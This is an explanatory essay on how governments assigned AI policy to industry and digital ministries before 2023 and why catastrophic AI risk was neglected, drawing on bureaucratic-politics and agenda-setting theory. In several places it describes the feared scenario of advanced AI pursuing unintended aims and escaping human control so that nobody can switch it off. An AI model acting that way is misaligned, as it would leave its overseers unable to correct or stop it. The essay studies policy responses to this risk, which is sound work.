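# Bureaucratic politics, agenda-setting and the early ownership of AI policy

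## How governments divided responsibility for AI before 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of national policy around 2016, after several years of rapid improvement in machine-learning tasks such as recognising images and translating text. Over the next six years, dozens of governments published AI plans. Most came from ministries of industry, science or digital affairs and dealt chiefly with economic growth, research, skills, privacy and fair treatment. During the same period, some researchers argued that far more capable systems might one day kill enormous numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Governments did very little about that possibility, partly because of how states assign new subjects to offices and which problems get officials' attention, both of which political scientists study.

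Catastrophic AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. It covers a terrorist group using an AI system to help design a pathogen, and a system that pursues aims its makers never intended and that nobody can stop. It excludes serious but smaller harms, such as a biased hiring program or a fatal self-driving car crash.

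A remit is the set of matters that law or the government of the day assigns to a ministry, agency or committee. A frame is a description of an issue that determines what counts as the problem and what counts as a solution. If ministers describe AI as an industry in which their country lags, the obvious remedies are research grants and visas for engineers. If they describe it as a threat to privacy, the obvious remedy is data-protection law. Under either frame, officials have little reason to draw up an emergency plan.

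### Who held AI policy

In the United States, responsibility for AI went to the President's science advisers. The Obama administration chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016, and that October it produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The White House uses the council to coordinate research policy across federal agencies. The White House science office and the Department of Commerce chaired the subcommittee, and its members were twenty departments and agencies and seven offices of the President's own staff. The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council all belonged, so bodies that deal with wars and disasters were represented. The subcommittee was asked to follow the state of the art, watch for technical milestones,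 share good practice and advise on research priorities, but not to plan for contingencies.

President Trump left AI with the same science council. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), one of the council's committees coordinated the work, and the agencies with duties were those that did AI research, used AI, funded education or regulated applications. But the order also required the President's national security adviser to organise, within 120 days, a plan for protecting the American advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The concern was that a rival would acquire the technology or overtake the United States in it.

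Britain divided AI between its business department and its digital department. In April 2018 the heads of both, Greg Clark and Matt Hancock, announced the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), an agreement with more than fifty companies and organisations. The government valued it at almost £1 billion, including nearly £300 million of private investment. The deal was part of the national industrial strategy, which listed AI and data among four "Grand Challenges" for the economy. Ministers set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation alongside it, and a new team called the Office for AI took charge of AI policy across government. When a House of Lords committee reported on AI that year, the two departments and the Office for AI replied in the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018). The secretaries of state for business and digital affairs wrote the forewords to the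 UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021).

China's arrangement was similar, despite its very different political system. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English. A high-level group on science and technology reform directed the work overall, and an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology handled it day to day. By December the industry ministry had issued its own three-year plan for the AI industry, also available in DigiChina's *Translation*.

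The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) grew out of the Digital Single Market, the EU's programme for online trade and data. The Commission proposed to work out the details with national governments within "the existing European platform of national initiatives to digitise industry". When the Council of the European Union, where those governments meet, circulated the paper, its staff marked it with 22 subject codes. These included telecommunications, data protection, employment, energy, consumer affairs and cybersecurity, but not civil protection.

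Other cases look similar. Canada entrusted its 2017 AI strategy, which funded scientists and centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, to CIFAR, a research institute. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that came from its committee on the digital economy. The European Commission, however, moved from promotion to binding law with its 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which sorted uses of AI by the danger they posed to health, safety and fundamental rights.

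### What the documents were for

The table sets out five of the main documents by date, with the offices behind them.

| Date | Document | Body that wrote or hosted it | Main aim | Mentions catastrophic AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Report of the National Science and Technology Council | White House science office and Department of Commerce, with other agencies | Survey the uses of AI and advise on research, regulation and the workforce | Yes |
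| July 2017 | State Council plan, translated by DigiChina | State Council, with an office in the science ministry | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Not in its passages on risk, law and supervision |
| April 2018 | Communication of the European Commission | European Commission, building on the Digital Single Market | Raise investment and use of AI, prepare workers, settle ethical and legal rules | No |
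| February 2019 | White House executive order | The President, with a committee of the science council | Keep American leadership in AI | No |
| September 2021 | UK government strategy | Business and digital departments and the Office for AI | Make Britain a "global AI superpower" | Yes |

The numerical targets in early government AI strategies were economic. China's planners wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The European Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to total more than €20 billion by the end of 2020, and committed about €1.5 billion of its own. The White House followed its 2016 report with a second one on automation, jobs and the economy.

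Rights came next, often as a means to growth. In October 2017, the Union's heads of government asked for an approach to AI that kept "a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards". The Commission promised ethics guidelines and argued that Europe's strict data law would build trust and so give its companies a competitive edge. Trump's order likewise linked civil liberties and privacy to public confidence, which it tied to realising the technology's potential. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found the same pattern of adding ethics to economic strategy across 63 American federal documents.

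These texts often use the word "safety", but readers can easily misinterpret it. For the European Commission it meant mostly product safety: whether the existing rules for machinery, medical devices and toys would still work, and who would pay when a robot did damage. The American order mentioned it in connection with testing AI products and opening federal data to researchers. The Chinese case is harder to interpret. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", planned a system of security assessment, and listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. That phrase might refer to machines turning against people, but the planners did not explain it. They named employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term as the issues supervisors should watch.

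### Warnings that reached officials

Governments had probably been told of the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book arguing that a machine much more capable than people could pursue its goals in ways people could not correct, possibly causing human extinction. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangers from technology, released a mildly worded open letter in support of research on making AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. The attached list of research priorities included how to keep control of very capable systems.

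Such concerns also reached the government through official channels. The White House held a workshop on safety and control for AI in June 2016, and its request for public comment that month drew 161 responses. One was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that had worked on the control problem for years. Although MIRI wanted far more from government, its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the administration's eventual report "very promising", largely because the report acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

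The European Commission's staff had access to similar material. A footnote to the 2018 communication cites the Asilomar principles, a list from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others, as an example of international work on AI ethics. One of those principles is that catastrophic or existential risks from AI call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. The Commission adopted the general idea of ethical guidelines but not that principle. Britain's 2021 strategy cited *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI.

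A footnote proves only that someone on the drafting team knew of a source, not that a minister had read it or that the drafter found it convincing. Still, ignorance cannot be the full explanation in Washington, London or Brussels. The evidence for Beijing is weaker because it consists of little more than the plan's own wording.

### What counts as neglect

The last column of the table cannot by itself show that a government neglected catastrophic AI risk, because neglect depends on what the government did. Here, a government neglected the risk if it made no body answerable for it, set aside no money to reduce it, and agreed on no steps for preventing a catastrophe or coping with one. A government can discuss a danger in print and still neglect it, or, in principle, prepare for a danger without mentioning it in its published strategy. Trump's order allowed the security plan to be classified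 in full or in part, and a public record will always omit some of what security agencies do.

The British strategy of 2021 went further than any other document in the table. In it, ministers wrote that the government took the long-term risk seriously, and they gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating work across government to assess it. That made the Office something like an owner, but it had no stated power to act on the assessments. The last of ten actions on governance was to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy listed no sum for either commitment, while it recorded £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service. Its summary placed the work on catastrophic risks among steps for the "next 12 months and beyond", and ministers left the wider approach to emerging technologies to a National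 Resilience Strategy that they had yet to publish. By the test of owner, budget and plan, this was still neglect, though less complete than saying nothing about the risk.

### Two explanations

The first possible explanation, the location explanation, is that officials neglected catastrophic AI risk because the bodies in charge of AI had other jobs, incentives and tools. A business ministry can offer grants, tax relief and help with hiring, and its minister hopes to announce investment. A digital ministry writes rules on data. If an official in either ministry had come to believe the danger was real, it would have been outside their remit, there would have been no programme to attach it to, and colleagues would have had good reason to see it as a distraction from the work they were judged on. If this explanation is right, governments would have done more about the risk had they given AI to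 the offices that plan for pandemics and attacks, even if nobody's opinion of the risk had changed. The division of labour described above fits this explanation well but supports it only weakly, because business and digital ministries would have written much the same documents if every official in them had considered the danger and dismissed it.

The belief explanation is that officials neglected catastrophic AI risk because they, or the experts they trusted, thought it remote, unreal or impossible to act on. In the American report of 2016, for example, the council's technology committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that it should have "little impact on current policy". People who hold such a view will act on it in any department, so an emergency-planning office full of them would have set the matter aside too. Different things would change each of the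 three beliefs. An official who thinks the danger real but fifty years away may move quickly after a technical surprise, while one who thinks it real and close, but beyond anything a government could do, needs a workable proposal.

The explanations are compatible, and each cause may have helped to produce the other. Governments gave AI to industry and digital ministries partly because they already saw it as an industrial and digital subject. Officials there then drew much of their advice from people with a stake in the field's growth, so the choice of ministry may in turn have shaped what officials believed about AI. Britain's AI Council, whose members came from industry, universities and the public sector, called for a national strategy and then helped to gather the evidence for it. The resulting strategy fits poorly with a strict version of either explanation. Two departments responsible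 for growth included catastrophic risk in their list of actions, although their remits gave them little reason to do so. They also declared that they took the danger seriously, but committed no money to it.

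## Bureaucratic politics: how an office's job shapes what it sees

The location explanation assumes that an official's post affects what the official notices, wants and can do. Political scientists have argued over that assumption since the 1960s, mostly by studying American foreign and defence policy. Those who accept it hold a view called bureaucratic politics, in which government decisions result from bargaining among offices with different interests rather than from one actor's reasoned choice. Critics have found many exceptions, some of which bear directly on AI. If there were none, anyone who knew that Britain had given AI to its business and digital departments could have predicted most of what the government would do about catastrophic AI risk.

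### One decision, three explanations

The classic statement is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968), in which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of a single decision, President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba. He published the argument in a journal in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, the "ExCom", most of whom at first wanted to bomb the sites. A week later he ordered the blockade instead.

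Under the rational-actor model, an analyst treats the government as one person who has goals, lists the options, estimates what would follow from each and picks the best. The analyst has explained a decision once it looks like a sensible way to reach a plausible goal. Kennedy's options ran from doing nothing, through diplomacy, to bombing or invading. He chose a blockade, which was firm without being an attack, left the next move to the Soviet leader, and meant that any clash would happen at sea near Cuba, where the United States was much stronger.

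The organisational-process model treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations that run on routines, so leaders can choose only among the things those organisations already know how to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had in mind a small strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for war with Cuba and produced a scheme to bomb the missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing an American naval base. Their manuals classed the missiles as mobile, which seemed to call for bombing over a wide area. Officials established only in the second week that moving the missiles would take six days, and by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. According to the model, he rejected the small strike largely because no organisation had one ready.

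Under the governmental-politics model, the decision to blockade resulted from bargaining among officials with different jobs, stakes and influence. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared a nuclear war and argued for the blockade. The President's brother Robert compared a surprise air raid to Pearl Harbor. These two and Theodore Sorensen, the President's special counsel, were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. The military chiefs and the head of the CIA wanted to bomb, and their support seems to have made Kennedy warier of bombing.

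The published text of Britain's 2021 AI strategy, which declared concern about catastrophic risk but committed no money to it, fits the same three explanations. Ministers may have judged the danger real but distant, and so thought it justified a promise to study it but not a programme. Two departments with long experience of growth measures may have produced more of them, and responded to an unfamiliar problem with their usual promise to coordinate. Or some of those involved may have pressed for action while others protected the document's economic purpose, and a few sentences were the easiest concession to make.

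That flexibility is a weakness in the theory. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, sorted models of policymaking by how many people decide, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. The organisational-process and governmental-politics models, which Allison meant to be distinct, could both fall into the same category, with many decision-makers who have conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information. Bendor and Hammond also thought the governmental-politics model far too complicated. It includes so many factors, among them personality, old debts, friendships, skill and misunderstandings, that it can't rule out any outcome.

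Bendor and Hammond also complained that Allison did not properly separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs about how to reach them, and this complaint matters more for AI. Following earlier work by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, they expected officials with different goals to bargain, and officials who share a goal but disagree about the facts to try persuasion first. An industry official and a researcher worried about AI presumably both want to avoid mass death. Evidence might end their dispute if the official doubts that AI could cause it, but will probably do much less if the official is protecting a grants budget.

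### Where officials sit and what they defend

"Where you stand depends on where you sit" is often called Miles's law, after Rufus Miles, who supervised examiners in the U.S. Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s. One examiner, who had severely criticized an agency's spending, accepted a better-paid job there and was soon defending the spending he had attacked. Allison adopted the saying, though he credited it to someone else, and thought it applied especially well to disputes over budgets and equipment.

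Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the White House's national security staff, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that each organisation has an "essence", which is its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight hardest for work that belongs to the essence and are indifferent to work that does not. The dominant group in the US Air Force, for example, flew combat aircraft and cared much less about transporting the Army's soldiers. The essence of an industry ministry is probably promoting companies and research, which is very different from planning for the loss of control over a technology.

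One might still expect such a ministry to claim the subject, if only to keep it from others. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs mapped government as territory. Each bureau has a heartland where it alone decides, surrounded by zones where it shares influence with others. Between the bureaus is a no-man's-land where many have a say and none leads. Downs expected constant disputes over the borders. In 2018 catastrophic AI risk was in no-man's-land in most capitals, because industry, digital, defence and emergency-planning officials could each have made a case for taking it on but none had a duty to.

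In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why officials may leave such issues unclaimed. He argued that agency heads often value autonomy above size. They want a distinctive task, few rivals and few people entitled to interfere, and they will turn down work that threatens this. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. Wilson thought a prudent agency head would avoid tasks that were far from the agency's central mission or likely to create hostile constituencies. The risk of losing control of AI had both drawbacks for an industry ministry, because an official who took it seriously might have to restrain the companies the ministry existed to help.

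Concern for territory can make offices fight over a job they all want, but it can also leave each of them content to let another take a job that none wants. In October 1962, for example, the Air Force and the CIA both wanted to fly over western Cuba. Their argument over whose pilots would go was one reason ten days passed between the decision to look there and the flight that found the missiles.

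This account assumes that officials' positions determine their views. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) used Allison's own case, the Cuban missile crisis, to argue that they often do not. McNamara argued for restraint, although he ran the department that contained the armed forces. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy called in, had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the President. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the defence secretary wanted diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Krasner concluded that the values these men already held had determined their aims. However, nearly all his examples are political appointees or personal confidants. The generals in the missile crisis did urge force, as their positions would suggest, so Miles's law may hold better for people who have spent a career in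 one organisation.

A statistical test produced a more awkward result for the theory. Robert Art, another early critic, had conceded in 1973 that officials would probably get their way on "bread and butter" issues that neither the president nor Congress much cared about. The make-up of the American fleet looked like such an issue. The Navy has rival branches of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and its uniformed head, the chief of naval operations, usually comes from one of them. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested whether chiefs favoured their own branch. He used budgets from 1956 to 1988 to estimate how the share of procurement money spent on aircraft varied with the chief's branch, allowing for wars and any long-run trend. The chief's branch made no statistically significant difference. The only significant factor was a long-run decline in the share spent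 on aircraft.

Aircraft took an average of 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under Admiral Elmo Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under his three predecessors, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet Zumwalt said in his memoirs that he had corrected a bias towards aviation. Submariners who became chief did not devote a larger share of new construction to submarines. Rhodes could explain changes in the fleet much better by looking at officers' ideas about what naval war was like.

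This counts against the view that leaders simply serve the part of an organisation they come from, and it gives some support to the belief explanation. It is weaker evidence about remits, because all those admirals held the same post and were buying ships and aircraft for the same Navy. Testing the effect of remit would mean comparing what the Navy bought with what an organisation with a different job would have bought with the same money. There is also some evidence that budgets respond to pressure from existing programmes. James Lebovic's *Riding Waves or Making Waves?* (1994), which split American defence spending between 1981 and 1993 by service and type of weapon, found that weapon budgets rose as programmes became more diverse. If civilian budgets behave similarly, a risk that no programme addresses starts at a disadvantage whoever is in charge.

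### A briefing reaches an industry ministry

Imagine that in 2018 a research institute sends a briefing to an industry ministry. The institute argues that within a few decades developers could build AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended and that nobody can switch off. It asks the government to pay for research on the problem and to make an official responsible for it. The ministry's small AI team is halfway through writing a growth strategy. There are at least four ways the ministry's remit could stop the briefing from having any effect: through attention, incentives, tools and recruitment.

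Attention comes first because the briefing has to reach someone who will think about it. Allison observed that organisations prepare for standard scenarios and notice little else. Fighter pilots in the US Tactical Air Command trained to fight enemy aircraft, even when a war in which soldiers needed air support was more likely. The ministry's AI team tracks investment, start-ups, graduates and rival countries' spending. When a paper comes in, a junior official notes which industry it concerns and how many jobs are at stake. The briefing has no entry under either heading, so the official files it with the papers on ethics without anyone having considered its argument.

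A single ministry could easily lose a briefing in this way, but it is harder to see how a whole government could. Bendor and Hammond objected that Allison had made organisations look stupider than their members, when many people working in parallel can catch what one would miss. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work separately on the same essential component. If each of *n* teams has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty departments and agencies sat on the American subcommittee on AI in 2016. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of spotting the danger, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 88 per cent.

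The calculation assumes that the twenty are independent of one another. If they all relied on the same advisers, or all thought of AI as an industry, they would tend to miss the same things, and the true figure would be lower. The American officials' 2016 report showed that they did notice, so inattention cannot explain the neglect in Washington.

Suppose an official in the ministry reads the briefing and is worried by it. The team's managers judge it on how much investment it helps to bring in. A plan for loss of control would attract no company and lead to no opening ceremony, and nobody would get credit if it prevented a disaster. If the official presses the point, firms that the ministry has spent months courting may complain, and colleagues may ask why the AI team is talking down AI. So the official settles for a sentence in the strategy about long-term risks. Earmarked money from the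 finance ministry, or a minister who asked about the subject every month, would change these incentives even if nobody's opinion of the danger changed.

The minister might be convinced too, and ask what can be done. The ministry can offer its usual grants and tax relief and invite executives to a meeting, but little more. It cannot inspect a laboratory, make a developer report a dangerous result or order anybody to turn a system off, and in 2018 there is no accepted test of controllability that it could require. So its officials turn the problem into one they can handle and offer a research grant for "trustworthy AI". The grant may do some good, but it may also go to projects with a quicker commercial return. Kennedy had a similar difficulty with the air strike, because his organisations could not supply what he wanted. Officials in such a ministry may conclude from their own limited powers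 that nothing can be done about the risk, when the government as a whole could quite possibly do something.

Recruitment determines who reads the briefing. An industry ministry hires economists, lawyers and people who know business, and it borrows technical advice from companies and universities. Little in the staff's training or daily work gives them a reason to think about catastrophe, and the briefing may strike them as science fiction. Bendor and Hammond described what happened when the US Army Corps of Engineers, which civil engineers had long dominated, took on environmental analysts. The analysts asked questions about water projects that were ordinary in their own field but seemed foreign to the engineers. A few people from nuclear safety or epidemic planning might likewise bring unfamiliar questions to an AI team.

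The choice of ministry can thus also shape belief through hiring. The economists sincerely think the danger is unreal, but the ministry employs them, rather than people who think otherwise, because of the job it was given. Their disbelief causes the neglect, but a full explanation also has to include why the ministry hired them.

Because the obstacles come in sequence, removing one may produce no change that outsiders can see. For example, if a ministry hires an AI safety specialist but still has no power over developers and no budget for the subject, the hire will mostly improve the ministry's memos.

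### When offices get their way

Andrew Imbrie, a fellow at Georgetown University and a former State Department official, applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019). He was concerned with whether armed forces and governments would manage to adopt AI, and did not discuss catastrophe. One of his examples, which fits Halperin's account, was the US Navy's decision not to turn the X-47B, an experimental pilotless aircraft, into a permanent programme. Imbrie gave four conditions under which bureaucratic politics matters most, without claiming that it always matters, and argued that AI policy met them.

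One condition is the absence of a crisis. Agencies pursue their own concerns in quiet times but tend to defer to the president in an emergency, when the public rallies behind the president. Imbrie pointed out that neither the United States nor China was making decisions about AI in an immediate crisis. Catastrophic AI risk caused no such crisis up to 2022 either, and this condition held more plainly than the other three.

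Imbrie also argues that bureaucratic politics matters more while officials are formulating or implementing a policy. Leaders have more influence when they set the agenda and when they choose among the finished options. Some twenty countries had AI strategies by 2019, so his War on the Rocks article placed AI at the stage of formulation and implementation. This seems right for AI in general, but catastrophic AI risk had barely reached the agenda. Agenda-setting, the subject of John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, is where Imbrie thought leaders were strongest. Presidents and prime ministers had announced that AI was about growth and national leadership before most of the drafting began. Catastrophic risk may therefore have been left out at the stage when offices had the least influence. But Imbrie added that officials can influence a leader's choice by how they describe and order the options,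 so they may still have played a significant part in the omission.

The third condition concerns who decides. Career staff take a longer view than political appointees and are more attached to their organisations. Imbrie's evidence was that most leaders understood little about AI, so career civil servants and experts would end up deciding its purposes, safety procedures and funding. This is plausible, but the people who understood AI were not necessarily the ones who made the decisions. In Britain, ministers and the outsiders on the AI Council also contributed to the 2021 strategy.

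Finally, offices have more influence over how scarce resources are divided than over the use of force, which takes up the chief executive's own time and attention. Early AI policy was largely about resources. In its 2020 budget request, the US Defense Department planned to invest less than $1 billion in AI, despite all the talk of a contest with China. But whether an issue is treated as a question of resources also depends on what leaders believe. If a president had thought that AI might kill millions of people, he would presumably have treated it like a war, and offices would have had less influence over it.

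Krasner had taken this point much further. A president appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them, decides whose advice to hear and has a large say in every bureau's budget. Krasner conceded that bureaus sometimes make policy on their own, because some options never reach the president and others are considered only briefly. But he held that this happens only when the president is not paying attention, and that what presidents attend to depends on their values. He also objected on moral grounds that blaming the bureaucracy, which voters cannot hold responsible, excuses the people elected to run it.

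Art objected that senior officials often share a way of thinking, which leaves them little to bargain over. Bendor and Hammond recounted that he cited the American interventions in Korea and the Dominican Republic, where the president's advisers agreed unanimously on using force once they thought nothing less would work. They also reported a 1975 test by Wilfrid Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when a president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

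These objections fit the American record on AI fairly well. When President Trump wanted a plan to protect the American advantage in AI, he ordered his national security adviser to organise one. A president who feared loss of control of AI could have given a similar order. The division of responsibility was therefore not a great barrier to a leader who wanted something done, and what Trump and the people around him believed or cared about has to explain why he gave no such order. Once a leader's attention was elsewhere, the remits of the science and industry offices could shape AI policy without interference.

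### What is left of the theory

An official's post does not dictate the official's opinions, and policy cannot be predicted from a chart of departments. Rhodes tried roughly that kind of prediction in the case that should have been easiest, and it failed. A more modest claim withstands the criticism, and it does not require officials to be selfish. Krasner accepted that, at least in the short run, leaders must work with the procedures and capabilities their organisations have. He thought this could not explain abrupt changes such as Nixon's visit to China, but that objection does not apply to six years in which governments did very little about a risk.

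Bendor and Hammond complained that Allison wrote about politics inside a hierarchy but hardly mentioned the hierarchy. They returned to Warner Schilling's study of the American defence budget for 1950. After the Second World War, reformers proposed regrouping the land, sea and air forces into commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. Schilling argued that this would not have ended the quarrels, but would have turned some disputes between services into disputes inside a command, and vice versa. Different people would then have settled them by comparing different things.

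The location explanation is most defensible when it applies this idea to AI. In an industry ministry, a proposal to spend £10 million on the risk of losing control of AI competes with grants for start-ups, and officials compare the two by what they will do for the economy. In an emergency-planning office, it competes with flood defences and vaccine stocks, and officials are used to paying for things that may never be needed. British planners keep a register that ranks dangers such as floods and pandemics by likelihood and impact. Officials in the two offices could rank the proposal quite differently even if they thought a catastrophe equally likely.

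It is uncertain how far this applies outside Washington, since nearly all the evidence concerns American defence and foreign policy. A British prime minister also appoints and dismisses ministers, so Krasner's argument should apply in Britain with little change. It should be weaker in the European Commission, whose president has to work with the members that national governments nominate.

It also matters a good deal which office we imagine in charge. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, was about as closely involved with threats and defence as an American AI body could be. According to a January 2020 article in War on the Rocks, it was investigating how the United States could remain the world leader in AI research and use algorithms safely and effectively. Security officials compare a proposal with what they already fear, and in 2019 many feared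 falling behind China.

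## Agenda-setting and issue ownership: why some AI problems were taken up

Presidents and ministers can act on only a few of the problems that officials, lobbyists and researchers bring to them. Between 2016 and 2022, they took up two AI problems, competitiveness and digital rights. Governments spent heavily because they worried that other countries would pull ahead in AI. They also issued guidelines and some laws on digital rights, such as privacy and fair treatment by automated systems. They wrote only a few paragraphs about catastrophic AI risk. Largely the same offices handled all three problems, so remits cannot fully explain why the problems fared so differently.

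The best-known account of how problems get official attention is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. His research on federal health and transport policy drew on 240 interviews, according to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016). In his account, which political scientists call multiple streams, problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and an issue reaches the agenda when somebody joins them.

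### The garbage can

Kingdon took the idea of separate streams from research on universities. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described "organized anarchies", whose members have inconsistent goals, only partly understand how their own organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision turn up independently, and people throw whatever they have into the decision that is open, as if into a bin. They seldom start with a problem and search for the best solution. The solution may well come first, as when a computer department looks for work its computers could do.

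Cohen and colleagues built a computer simulation of this with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, which they ran for twenty periods. Solving a problem takes energy, which stands for people's time and effort. The organisation makes a choice as soon as

0.6 × (energy spent on the choice so far) ≥ total energy required by the problems attached to it.

The factor of 0.6 allows for effort wasted because good solutions are scarce. The ten decision-makers together have 5.5 units of energy in each period, of which 3.3 are effective. Each problem requires 1.1 units when the organisation has a light load and 3.3 when it has a heavy one. Under a heavy load, attaching one more problem to a choice therefore uses all of the organisation's effective energy for a period. This gives a team trying to finish a strategy a reason to keep a hard problem out of it.

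The simulation also has a grid recording which problems can reach which choices. In one version every problem can reach every choice, and in another the important problems can reach many more choices than the rest. The location explanation is partly a claim about this kind of access. A warning about loss of control could reach the people writing an AI strategy, but it probably could not reach the yearly decisions about spending on disaster preparedness.

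### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon kept the idea that the streams are mostly independent, but reduced them from four to three by merging participants and occasions for choice into a single stream of politics.

In the problem stream, policymakers come to see some conditions as problems. They tolerate many bad conditions, and a condition becomes a problem only when they think they should do something about it. A worsening indicator, such as a rise in road deaths, may draw their attention to a condition. A focusing event, which is a sudden event such as a bridge collapse, may do so immediately. Officials also get feedback on existing programmes from auditors, complaints and their own staff.

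Proposals develop in the policy stream, among civil servants, academics, legislators' staff and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in the "primeval soup" from which life emerged, in extracts reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Specialists try an idea out over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and others amend it or combine it with other ideas. Years of this "softening up" get people used to the idea. A proposal survives if it is technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt it.

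The political stream consists of the national mood, interest groups and whoever is in government. Kingdon had the United States in mind. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40* (2024), report that later scholars gave parties a larger role when studying parliamentary systems and, for autocracies, treated the leader's expected approval as the main test of a proposal. The adaptation for autocracies matters for China, where the State Council set the direction for AI from the top.

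A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams. It may open because a problem suddenly looks urgent or because power changes hands. The person who joins them is a policy entrepreneur, who commits time, money or reputation to attaching a proposal to a problem and a political opening. Kingdon likened entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which they can prepare for but can't produce.

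He also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Catastrophic AI risk was at least briefly on the first list in Washington in 2016 and in London in 2021, but it did not get onto the second in either place. Political scientists call it a non-decision when an issue never comes up for decision.

### Competitiveness

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. Within days the South Korean government announced it would invest about a trillion won, or $860 million, in AI over five years. It was unclear how much of the money was new, but the match was a focusing event, and ministers already had a research budget they could use to respond.

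Most other governments relied more on indicators, such as totals for papers, patents, graduates, start-ups and investment, which officials could compare across countries. A White House research plan from October 2016 compared national output of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, and showed China ahead of the United States. Such an indicator can worsen every year without anyone being hurt. It also gives officials a rival to name in speeches, which is more effective than citing a trend alone.

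The policy stream already contained proposals that could be applied to AI. Industry and science ministries had paid for research centres, doctoral places and tax relief for decades, and could do the same for AI with little change. In Britain, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the AI industry for the government and published their recommendations in October 2017. Several, including money for more doctoral students, reappeared in the Sector Deal six months later. Hall and Pesenti were policy entrepreneurs by Kingdon's definition, although the government had asked them to carry out the review.

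The political stream was also favourable. Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, and added "industrial strategy" to the name of her business department. Her government needed industries to support under its new economic plan. Companies and universities wanted the funding, and few organised groups opposed it.

### Digital rights

Digital rights advocates could point to scandals. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend. The analysis covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants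 with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both sides' figures were broadly right. Statisticians soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general meet both standards of fairness.

That July the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to keep using COMPAS in sentencing, with warnings attached. The dispute still gave officials named victims, a measurable gap and a simple description of what was wrong, none of which required them to accept claims about future technology.

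The second scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers in London and New York reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. This was more a misuse of personal data than a failure of AI, but politicians worried about algorithms and elections did not distinguish carefully between the two.

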